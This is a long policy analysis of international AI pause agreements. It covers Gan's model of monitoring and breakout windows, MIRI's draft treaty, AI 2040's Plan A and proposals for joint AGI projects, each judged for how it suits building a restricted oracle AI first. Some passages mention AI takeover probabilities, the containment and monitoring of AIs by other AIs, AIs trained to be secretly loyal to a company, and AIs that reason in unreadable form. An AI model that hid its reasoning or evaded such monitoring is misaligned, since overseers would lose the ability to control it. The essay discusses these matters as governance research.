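In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement is therefore possible only if each country can buy enough inspection to prevent cheating for no more than it stands to gain, which here is 1.5 units. At that limit, the time a breakout needs to succeed is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a breakout can succeed in less time, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough inspection.

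At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to overtake, so an m of 0.0319 is enough. At that rate inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Such light monitoring still deters the follower because a one-in-three chance of being caught within the 12 months and losing 1.5 is enough to offset the chance of gaining 0.7.

It also means a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at this level deters a government that makes the same calculation as Gan, but gives little protection from one that is reckless or miscalculates. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would require an m of 0.19 at the start and cost about 5.2 units, more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

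### Why the response window shrinks

A pause on AI research doesn't stop anyone from building data centres. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps doubling every six months. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year, but a breakout that begins in month 12 starts with twice the research capacity of one that begins on the first day. Neither country has advanced its AI during the pause, so the follower has the same gap to close and closes it faster.

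The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. It doesn't halve each year, because more computing power speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
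| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would do better to abandon the agreement than to pay for the inspections it needs. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the window passes the critical length of 6.89 months.

A slow response uses up part of the window, so cooperation ends sooner. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after inspectors raise the alarm, cooperation lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

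In this model, the window shrinks while both sides comply only because computing power grows. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would therefore stop the shrinking, though Gan doesn't work out that case, and inspectors would also have to check chip production.

Gan examines two other ways to extend the agreement. One is for the countries to commit to equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. The follower otherwise learns about safety at half the leader's rate, and in the simulation of a 36-month pause, bringing it up to the leader's level cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in his payoffs, reducing it to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspection. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation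 lasts until month 25.5.

Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect. At half the price, the countries can afford twice as much of it, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. Cooperation ends then because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a later breakout would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the main example, the countries never reach an agreement.

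A leader can also share knowledge to reward a follower for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for supremacy is high, it may or may not prevent a race, depending on the gap between the rivals. A leader with a restricted AI might offer its safety methods in such a pact, but it could hardly offer the system itself, because the follower could turn it into an agent.

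### Restricted-AI work of 9, 18 and 30 months

Gan doesn't discuss restricted AI, and the comparison below is simple arithmetic with his dates. Suppose Alder's government can halt every developer in the leading country, while Birch works in the follower country. Alder stops at the start of Gan's scenario and uses restricted AI to look for a safe way to build its successor.

If the work needs nine months, Alder's country can halt alone and finish three months before Birch would catch up in month 12. Alder can then stay ahead, because Birch's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability.

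If the work needs 18 months, Birch would overtake Alder six months before it was finished. A mutual pause that holds until month 18.9 would allow enough time, but with less than a month to spare. A one-month delay in responding to a breakout would end cooperation in month 14.8, more than three months too early. A sensible negotiator would therefore want the agreement to include verified safety research from the start, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

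Work that needs 30 months also outlasts that agreement. For cooperation to last long enough, monitoring must cost about half of Gan's price, which extends cooperation to month 31.8. The countries must also respond quickly. Cooperation lasts until month 30.6 with a one-month delay, but only until month 25.4 with a two-month delay.

These results depend on Birch being a follower that mostly copies. If Birch had the leader's computing power and didn't need to copy, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so Alder couldn't finish even the nine-month programme during a unilateral halt. Rivals this close also couldn't start a mutual pause at Gan's price for monitoring, because 4.4 months is already below the critical window. By his formulas, halving that price would sustain a mutual pause for only about five months, while cutting it to a quarter would sustain one for about 18.

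The comparison also assumes that the terms of the pause let Alder do the work. The countries in Gan's model stop all research that increases capability. Using an existing model to answer questions about alignment would probably count as safety research. Training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch might not, since Bengio expects it to be more capable than current models of the same size. If inspectors refused to allow it, Alder would have the time to train a Scientist AI but not the permission.

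### What the dates rest on

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author working paper by Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. He says he checked all of it. The paper's dates depend on his particular numbers, but its argument that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window does not.

The payoffs are the weakest part. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence for the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The payoff table also uses much lower risks than his own simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. When he puts the simulated risks into the payoffs, the agreement can't begin for the first six months. A race would be so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather wait than restart, and the follower would know it. Safety research gradually makes a race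 more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable in month 6.1. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4, which is too short for the 18-month programme.

At the baseline price, the agreement also breaks down when the risk is lower. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, each country has less to gain from pausing, and cooperation ends almost immediately. In this model, an agreement can hold only if the danger is great enough to make pausing worthwhile, but not so great that no country would carry out the threat that enforces the agreement.

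Gan also treats a breakout as a success once the follower's AI is better than the leader's frozen AI. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes development first. If governments cared only about who finishes first, the follower would have little to gain from cheating. Governments have reason to fear a breakout only if a temporary advantage is useful in itself, for instance in a military attack or a cyber operation.

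Some researchers reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They reason that the assumptions which make winning attractive also make the race extremely dangerous. A state that believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should expect its rival to consider war to prevent that, and should also fear losing control of the system.

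Under Gan's formula, a lone breakout would have a lower payoff than the 2.5 from mutual restraint if its chance of catastrophe were above 34%, instead of the 20% he assumes. Neither country would then want to break out if it trusted the other to hold back. Monitoring would still be useful, but its role would be to reassure each country that the other was holding back.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where one situation turns into the other. In their model, racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, and they compare the harm from that loss with the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that somebody can build the technology, the model gives two thresholds. If a state thinks losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, it races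 even if its rival has stopped. Above about 8.9 times, it stops even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, it stops only if it expects its rival to stop, which is the trust dilemma.

Unequal states can end up in Alder's position. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues argue that public and official concern about AI has been rising, which would move states towards a voluntary pause. They cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which measures how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

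An agreement may fail even with favourable payoffs. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, meaning that neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If each expects the other to cheat, both cheat. Cooperation can hold under certain conditions in this model, but it is unclear whether two suspicious governments would reach it.

Work on a safe successor under the restricted-first plan may also yield benefits less steadily than the safety research in Gan's model. The model's countries accumulate safety knowledge steadily, so a pause that ends early still leaves them better off. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds. If Alder has to abandon the successor work after 18 of 30 months, it may have learned a great deal, or it may have a partial design that is useless until somebody completes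 it.

The results depend most on what is assumed to happen after the leader finishes. With a 24-month mutual pause and the same safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the follower's programme stops being dangerous at that point and 79% if it continues to completion. Gan suggests that the first case could arise if the leader used its AI to intervene defensively.

A leader that can't or won't stop the follower can still help it become safer. Gan models a 12-month halt by the leader alone, again with the follower's programme running to completion. The chance of catastrophe is 94% if the follower continues with its own weaker safety research. It falls to 62% if the follower's research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower keeps its own programme but adopts half of what the leader learns.

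## Draft plans for an international pause

Gan's model estimates how long two countries could keep up a pause, but it doesn't cover the agreement they would sign. The wording of that agreement matters to a developer that plans to build a restricted AI first, because a rule that stops dangerous training can also stop the restricted system. Two groups have written plans detailed enough to check for this problem. MIRI, which expects disaster from any superintelligence built with current methods, drafted a treaty that would ban large-scale training. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, proposed a deal that would soon let training resume below a limit that rises over time.

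### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft treaty with commentary on its articles. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

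The two countries would therefore lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

The draft limits how many floating-point operations (FLOP) developers can use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Developers could use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data for review and get written approval for the run from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training. For models that already exist when the agreement begins, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP.

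Companies have already passed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ban below that level to leave a margin for better training methods.

Enforcing the limits requires governments to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster would be of little use for evading the ban. Companies could keep their data centres and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the Executive Council could cap annual production.

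The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, and they would not need an inspector's approval for the run. If the restrictions slowed this progress tenfold, the same change would take about 42 years. How long the pause could last therefore depends heavily on controlling research as well as chips.

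A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, and inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours. The Council could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, a call for sanctions or a demand that the country give up AI hardware. As a last resort, members could act in self-defence to stop a project before it succeeded, for instance by disabling its data centres.

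The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them gather their own intelligence. But in a dispute between them, enforcement would depend on what each was prepared to do to the other.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the full agreement soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The agreement has no end date, but they suggest governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that could proceed carefully.

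### Restricted AI under the MIRI draft

Suppose Alder, the careful developer in the earlier example, wants to continue its restricted-AI work after the agreement takes effect. It can query existing models. It could also fine-tune one into a guardrail, Bengio's cheaper short-term option, if the training uses no more than 10²³ FLOP and inspectors approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

Training a new oracle from scratch would be harder. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a model learns efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with ten billion parameters would need about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the level that requires approval. Bengio's planned experiments with models below that size would fall close to the approval level, or well above it if he used more text. The largest oracle Alder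 could efficiently train under the ban would have about 90 billion parameters, so a Scientist AI on the scale of today's leading models would be illegal.

The draft would also restrict Alder's methods. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and Scientist AI depends on a new training objective. Officials might classify even small experiments as restricted research because Bengio expects gains in capability. A narrow oracle, such as a theorem checker, would be more likely to be permitted, because the draft encourages AI research on specific applications.

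A ban meant to give alignment researchers more time could thus stop them from building the system they planned to use, unless they received an exemption. Under the draft, the technical body may authorise safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Alder could apply under that clause, although the United States or China could veto the decision.

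The director-general would have to judge the system safe before anyone had trained it, which is the kind of prediction the limits on computation were meant to avoid. LawZero's mathematical argument might help, because it concerns the training process and doesn't depend on tests of a finished model. Officials would still have to decide whether the argument's assumptions held for a real training run.

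An exemption would also create a loophole. Alder's competitor, Birch, could describe its agent as an oracle, and Alder could later turn a real Scientist AI into an agent. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the treaty, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI from dangerous AI. Inspection would be easier if the exempted model had to stay in a monitored data centre, where inspectors could check how people used its answers.

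Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will solve alignment. They argue that early systems may be too weak to do so quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build and might not be trying to help. If Bengio is right, an oracle without goals would largely remove the worry about motives, but it might still be too weak to solve alignment quickly.

The draft's rules for existing models may also be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models could do little to advance superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people used finished models. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 already designed and ran alignment experiments by themselves. A treaty signed now would probably need some controls on use, and these might cover Alder's oracle.

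### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its Plan A as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story year by year. In 2029, the United States proposes a deal and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do with superintelligence. Companies declare their chips, each country inspects the other's data centres, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Most other countries join, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

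Research and training resume in 2030. The Consortium makes nearly all research public, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. It also prefers progress to come from larger data centres rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. In 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and its capabilities stop rising. Researchers then have five years to work on alignment before a gradual move towards superintelligence begins.

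The project also estimated outcomes under other plans. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's programme to lengthen its own lead. In Plan C, the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at almost full speed. Hamamoto reports that most of the figures below come from Eli Lifland, one of the project's six authors. They assume that governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

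| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

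Lifland calls the estimates rough best guesses, and his co-authors disagree with one another, putting the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race anywhere from 10% to 55%. They agree that Plan A is unlikely to happen and that a race is the most likely outcome. Even if governments carry out Plan A, Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of a takeover.

The deal might also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. According to Hamamoto, he guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, before the negotiations in the story begin. The project now suggests that the United States might first regulate its own companies and then seek an international deal.

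### Restricted AI under Plan A

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, includes a halt of about six months in 2029, during which Alder could train nothing new. After the halt, Alder would have far more freedom than under MIRI's draft. Training and experiments would take place in research data centres that technology companies own and both governments monitor. Anyone could buy computing time there and study the newest models, including those still in training. A non-profit such as LawZero would have the same access as a leading company's staff, but it would have to pay for a full-scale training run.

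Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. The plan sets no fixed limit on computation that would rule out a large oracle. A developer would also need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe enough. This requirement favours Alder, because a system without goals should be easier to defend as safe than an equally capable agent.

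Regulators could still reject Scientist AI. The transparency supplement gives the example of a new architecture that learns from less data but is also easier to interpret, and leaves governments to decide whether to allow it. Governments could face a similar choice with Scientist AI. They might value its honesty, or worry that other developers would use its methods to train agents with fewer chips.

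Alder would have to reveal those methods, though its model's parameters would stay secret. Birch could copy the design quickly, but the ceiling would also apply to Birch, so Alder could choose a slower method without letting Birch reach superintelligence first. In this respect, Plan A protects the restricted-first plan better than a promise by Alder's own government could.

The scenario relies mainly on containing agents. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a pause beginning in 2035, during which billions of AIs as able as top human experts would work on alignment in data centres they couldn't leave. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. Alexander hopes the contained AIs might eventually design a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove safe. LawZero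 is already trying to build something similar. If it succeeded before 2035, the Consortium could give more of the research to systems without goals and depend less on monitoring.

| Question | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer train a new oracle? | Freely if it is small and uses no restricted methods; with approval up to the ban; above that only with an exemption | Not during the 2029 halt; afterwards, with an accepted safety case |
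| At what scale? | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an older model | Any scale that keeps it below the capability ceiling |
| On whose computers? | Private ones, in monitored facilities if the cluster is larger than 16 H100s | Companies' research data centres, where anyone can buy time |
| Who decides that alignment is solved? | The United States and China by consensus, on criteria they have yet to settle | Regulators in the Consortium, after public scrutiny of the safety cases |
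| How long does the restraint last? | Possibly decades | Until 2040 in the story |

### Why Plan A would make research public

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues for letting outsiders watch AI companies' research in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Regulators now have to foresee every way a company might evade a rule. With this transparency, governments could set broader principles and rely on experts, including those at rival companies, to object as soon as somebody violated them. Outsiders would also be more likely to discover that a company had trained an AI to be secretly loyal to it.

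Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of AI that reasons in a form people can't read. A company might build such AI today to gain an advantage, even though it is harder to monitor. If competitors could copy the technique immediately, the company would have little reason to take the risk.

The drawback is that secret projects would learn from the published research. The supplement's very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and published only redacted reports, and 14% if they couldn't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. The project accepts the larger leak because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that better decisions about safety could make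 up for losing several years of slowdown.

Plan A's inspectors can count chips and check whether a data centre is training a model, but people have to judge whether a safety case is convincing, or whether a gap in the records is a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project. Many of these people would work for governments that want their own industries to advance. Public review would expose weak arguments, but the US and Chinese governments could still disagree about whether the same evidence justifies raising the ceiling. The most serious judgement would be whether to trust the AIs with more power in 2040, because nobody could reverse that step if it proved mistaken.

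### What delay costs

A pause also delays whatever good superintelligence could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered this cost for people alive today, who will die of age or disease without a great advance in medicine. He argued that they could therefore have reason to accept even a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

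About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If safe superintelligence prevented almost all of these deaths, a simplified calculation suggests that a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Plan A's ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 7.5 points. Lifland expects the plan to reduce the risk of a takeover by 47 points compared with a race.

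Perhaps half the people alive today would die before a fifty-year halt ended. Such a halt could pass the same test only if racing were likely to kill nearly everyone, which is what MIRI believes. Anyone who also counts future generations can justify a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

Alexander points out that other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a pause, and that advanced AI might help prevent them. As alignment research makes AI safer, waiting eventually becomes the greater risk. He thinks reaching that point would take decades, not centuries.

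Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean giving up valuable AI. They would limit the loss by keeping today's models in use and allowing new systems for narrow purposes such as medicine. Exempting restricted AI would reduce the loss further, since Bengio also wants Scientist AI to speed up science.

### A pause that never ends

The voting rules in MIRI's draft could prolong a pause after it had served its purpose. The Executive Council can change the limits only by consensus, so either the United States or China could refuse to lift them. It might refuse because it still doubted that alignment was solved or expected to lose the race that followed. Alder could then have a design for a safe successor but not be allowed to train it.

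Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment proves very difficult. Leaders could still end it early. An expiry date would prevent one country from prolonging the pause alone, but it would also encourage both countries to prepare for the race that would follow.

Permanent controls could also help an authoritarian government, because the agreement requires states to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight to limit abuse. They consider an unrestrained race more dangerous, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

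Plan A has a target date and loosens its limits in stages, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for one final vote. But the date could change, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if advised to by AIs that people had good reason to trust.

### What happens if a pause breaks down

A failed pause could leave the world in more danger than before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares the computing power that would build up under Plan A to dry tinder. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, he worries that if regulation collapsed, developers could quickly redirect this computing power toward making AI more capable.

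Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has computing power equal to about 280 million H100s in 2029, and in the story this grows to 60 billion by 2034. The United States is entitled to 35% of the total, which in 2034 would be 75 times the world's stock at the start of the deal. In Gan's model, too, growing computing power leaves less time to respond to a breakout.

Plan A is meant to deter cheating by placing each country's new data centres where its rival could threaten them. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep the United States from getting them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia.

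Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat wouldn't work. If the United States broke the deal and China responded by attacking American data centres, China would lose its own as well, which would immediately do huge damage to its economy. The United States might also have already moved its best models elsewhere. China could do better by joining the race, and if American leaders expected that, the threat wouldn't deter them.

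*Additional research for Plan A* allows for a version that limits chips more strictly and algorithms less. Stricter chip limits would leave less computing power to redirect, and inspectors could enforce this version more easily. Restricted-AI researchers would have more freedom to improve their methods but fewer chips for a full-scale training run.

MIRI's draft could limit the build-up of chips by capping production, but existing chips would remain. Scher and colleagues considered destroying those too. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of current AI, relying instead on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

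The AI Futures Project has another objection to an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S. Hamamoto reports that the group thinks such a deal could plausibly collapse within about ten years. Alignment researchers would have had no new models to study in the meantime, so the race would resume with less safety progress than under Plan A. An exemption for restricted AI would weaken this objection, because researchers could keep training and studying new systems.

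Even so, the authors say Plan S might be better than Plan A. Its rules are simpler, so inexperienced regulators would be less likely to get them wrong. The choice depends largely on how long a deal between the United States and China could last and how difficult alignment is.

### Countries that stay out and members that cheat

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could bring almost every other country into their agreement. Members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, but would deny chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. This threat would be more credible against a small country than against a nuclear power such as Russia.

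Plan A relies more on rewards. It gives countries other than the United States and China 45% of computing power and robots, most of it for nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or chip factories. Countries outside these groups would have less reason to join, but they would also be less able to build a rival system.

A member developing AI in secret could be harder to stop. Alexander reports the project's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the remainder would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a defender of the plan who, in reply to a sceptic, estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal.

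These estimates would no longer hold if somebody found a way to train dangerous AI with far fewer chips. Alexander concedes that once a university's computers were enough to train it, neither government could be sure that the other was complying. MIRI would restrict research that might reduce the number of chips needed. Plan A would also slow this research, but would publish most of the findings.

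The United States might also abandon the arrangement in Plan A. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would not leave it to private companies. AI is already unpopular, so a candidate could promise to take the companies over, which would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty with China. Alder might then have to continue its restricted-AI work inside a government project.

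## Plans for a single national or international project

A government that took over its AI companies would end the race between them, but not the race with foreign competitors. An international project could bring in those competitors only if their governments joined. Its members would still have to stop developers in countries that stayed out.

A national project therefore gains time only if the nearest foreign rival is further behind than the nearest domestic one. In the earlier example, Alder finishes its restricted-first plan in month twelve, four months after Birch has its agent. Suppose both companies are American and the US government merges them. If the nearest Chinese company needs twelve months to catch up, roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate for a rival, and two more to build its agent, it finishes in month fourteen, two months after Alder. If it needs only six months to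 catch up, as MIRI estimates, it finishes in month eight, the same month Birch would have, so the merger gains Alder no time.

Both calculations assume that the project does not change how the Chinese company and its government behave. Most of the dispute over national projects is about whether this is true.

### International designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one secure facility the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, the same threshold as the ban in MIRI's draft agreement. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs. Members would check one another's enforcement and withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from states that refused to join. The consortium would lower the training limit as training methods improved.

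Hausenloy and colleagues propose an international project that any state could join by treaty. All members would receive a share of the benefits, but fewer would take part in the most sensitive research. The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and they could not move to similar projects afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would own the models. They also give no voting rule, so members would have no agreed way to settle disputes over whether a system was safe enough to use.

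The consortium's research programme is close to a restricted-first plan. Its scientists would first try to build models that they could prove safe and that were as capable as GPT-4, then among the most capable models. They would slowly move on to stronger systems if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with general-purpose AI coming later. One of the safer designs they mention separates the model of the world from planning and acting, much as Scientist AI does.

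They accept that such designs carry a safety tax and could not compete with ordinary systems that had more computing power, so the research depends on the ban. *Taking control* (2023) likewise pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power, so that its scientists can study how to control AI without racing anyone. A leak could still undo much of this protection. If the scientists found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone outside who learned of it could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

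Hausenloy and colleagues don't consider whether governments would agree to the plan. They concede that one central institution might slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They cite Bengio, who had called for a network of publicly funded laboratories.

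A network of laboratories suits restricted AI in some ways. Several teams could build oracles independently and compare the answers, and a theft or a hostile government might compromise one laboratory without ending the effort. But there would be more sites to guard, and the laboratories would need a common rule on when a system could leave any of them. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how the network would vote and who would own its models, as they do for the consortium. LawZero would fit well into such a network, with Scientist AI as its first product.

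Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from the expectation that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for war or science. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the report with Rose Hadshar, set out a specific design in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), which he described as work in progress.

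Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project founded by a small group of democracies. They vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States has 52%. Members ban frontier training outside the project, protect the project with strong security, and divide control over the computers and the models' parameters so that no single country can take them over. MacAskill argues that most of the benefit comes from combining a monopoly on AGI development with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

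The temporary monopoly would give members room to slow down and work on alignment. They could use that time to build restricted AI first, although the goal is AGI. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win any decision that needed only a simple majority. This should make the project easier to accept in Washington, but allies who wanted an oracle could not insist on one if American officials preferred an agent. China would not be a founder, so the project would merge Alder with its allied competitors but leave out its most important foreign rival.

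### Why a monopoly might be the option that remains

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) arrive at an international monopoly by considering how the alternatives could fail. They argue that professional norms and national standards are too weak to restrain states competing for military power. The first multilateral option they examine is non-proliferation, in which a few leading powers keep a technology and prevent its spread, as they do with nuclear weapons. This is comparatively easy to set up, because the leading powers keep their position and tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting domestic activity.

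Non-proliferation does little to slow the leading powers. That was tolerable with nuclear weapons, because once a country could retaliate after any attack, one more warhead added little to its security. If every improvement in AI brings a further advantage, the United States and China will have reason to keep taking risks. Non-proliferation would protect Alder from a developer in a small country but not from Birch in China.

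The leading powers could instead accept limits on their own development and let others verify them. Emery-Xu and colleagues list 42 arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Inspectors would have to discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it, and each government would want to know that it would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed. A cap could even increase the danger by keeping many competitors at the same level, all close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

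Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that violations become harder to detect in time when an agreement permits some uses of computing power and forbids others. Forbidding all uses above a certain size is simpler. An exemption for oracles would be the sort of distinction they advise against. If a monopoly allowed only the joint project to own enough chips to train advanced AI, outside inspectors would have to find and count chips, but they would not have to judge whether a company's training run will produce an oracle or an agent.

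The joint body would control the supply of advanced chips, as a 1946 US government report proposed for uranium. If larger scale continues to produce better AI, a body that pooled the resources of the United States and the European Union might get so far ahead that nobody else would try to compete. Each major power could hold a digital key, and no training run would start without all of the keys. The members could also put the computers where any major power could destroy them, giving each a crude way to stop the project.

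Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible multilateral option, though they think it is too soon to tell which option will work for AI. They don't conclude that a monopoly is best, and they acknowledge that one state or group of states might capture a joint body. A monopoly needs less inspection because its members have already given up their own means of building advanced AI, but a government that refuses to let inspectors into its laboratories seems unlikely to hand those laboratories over.

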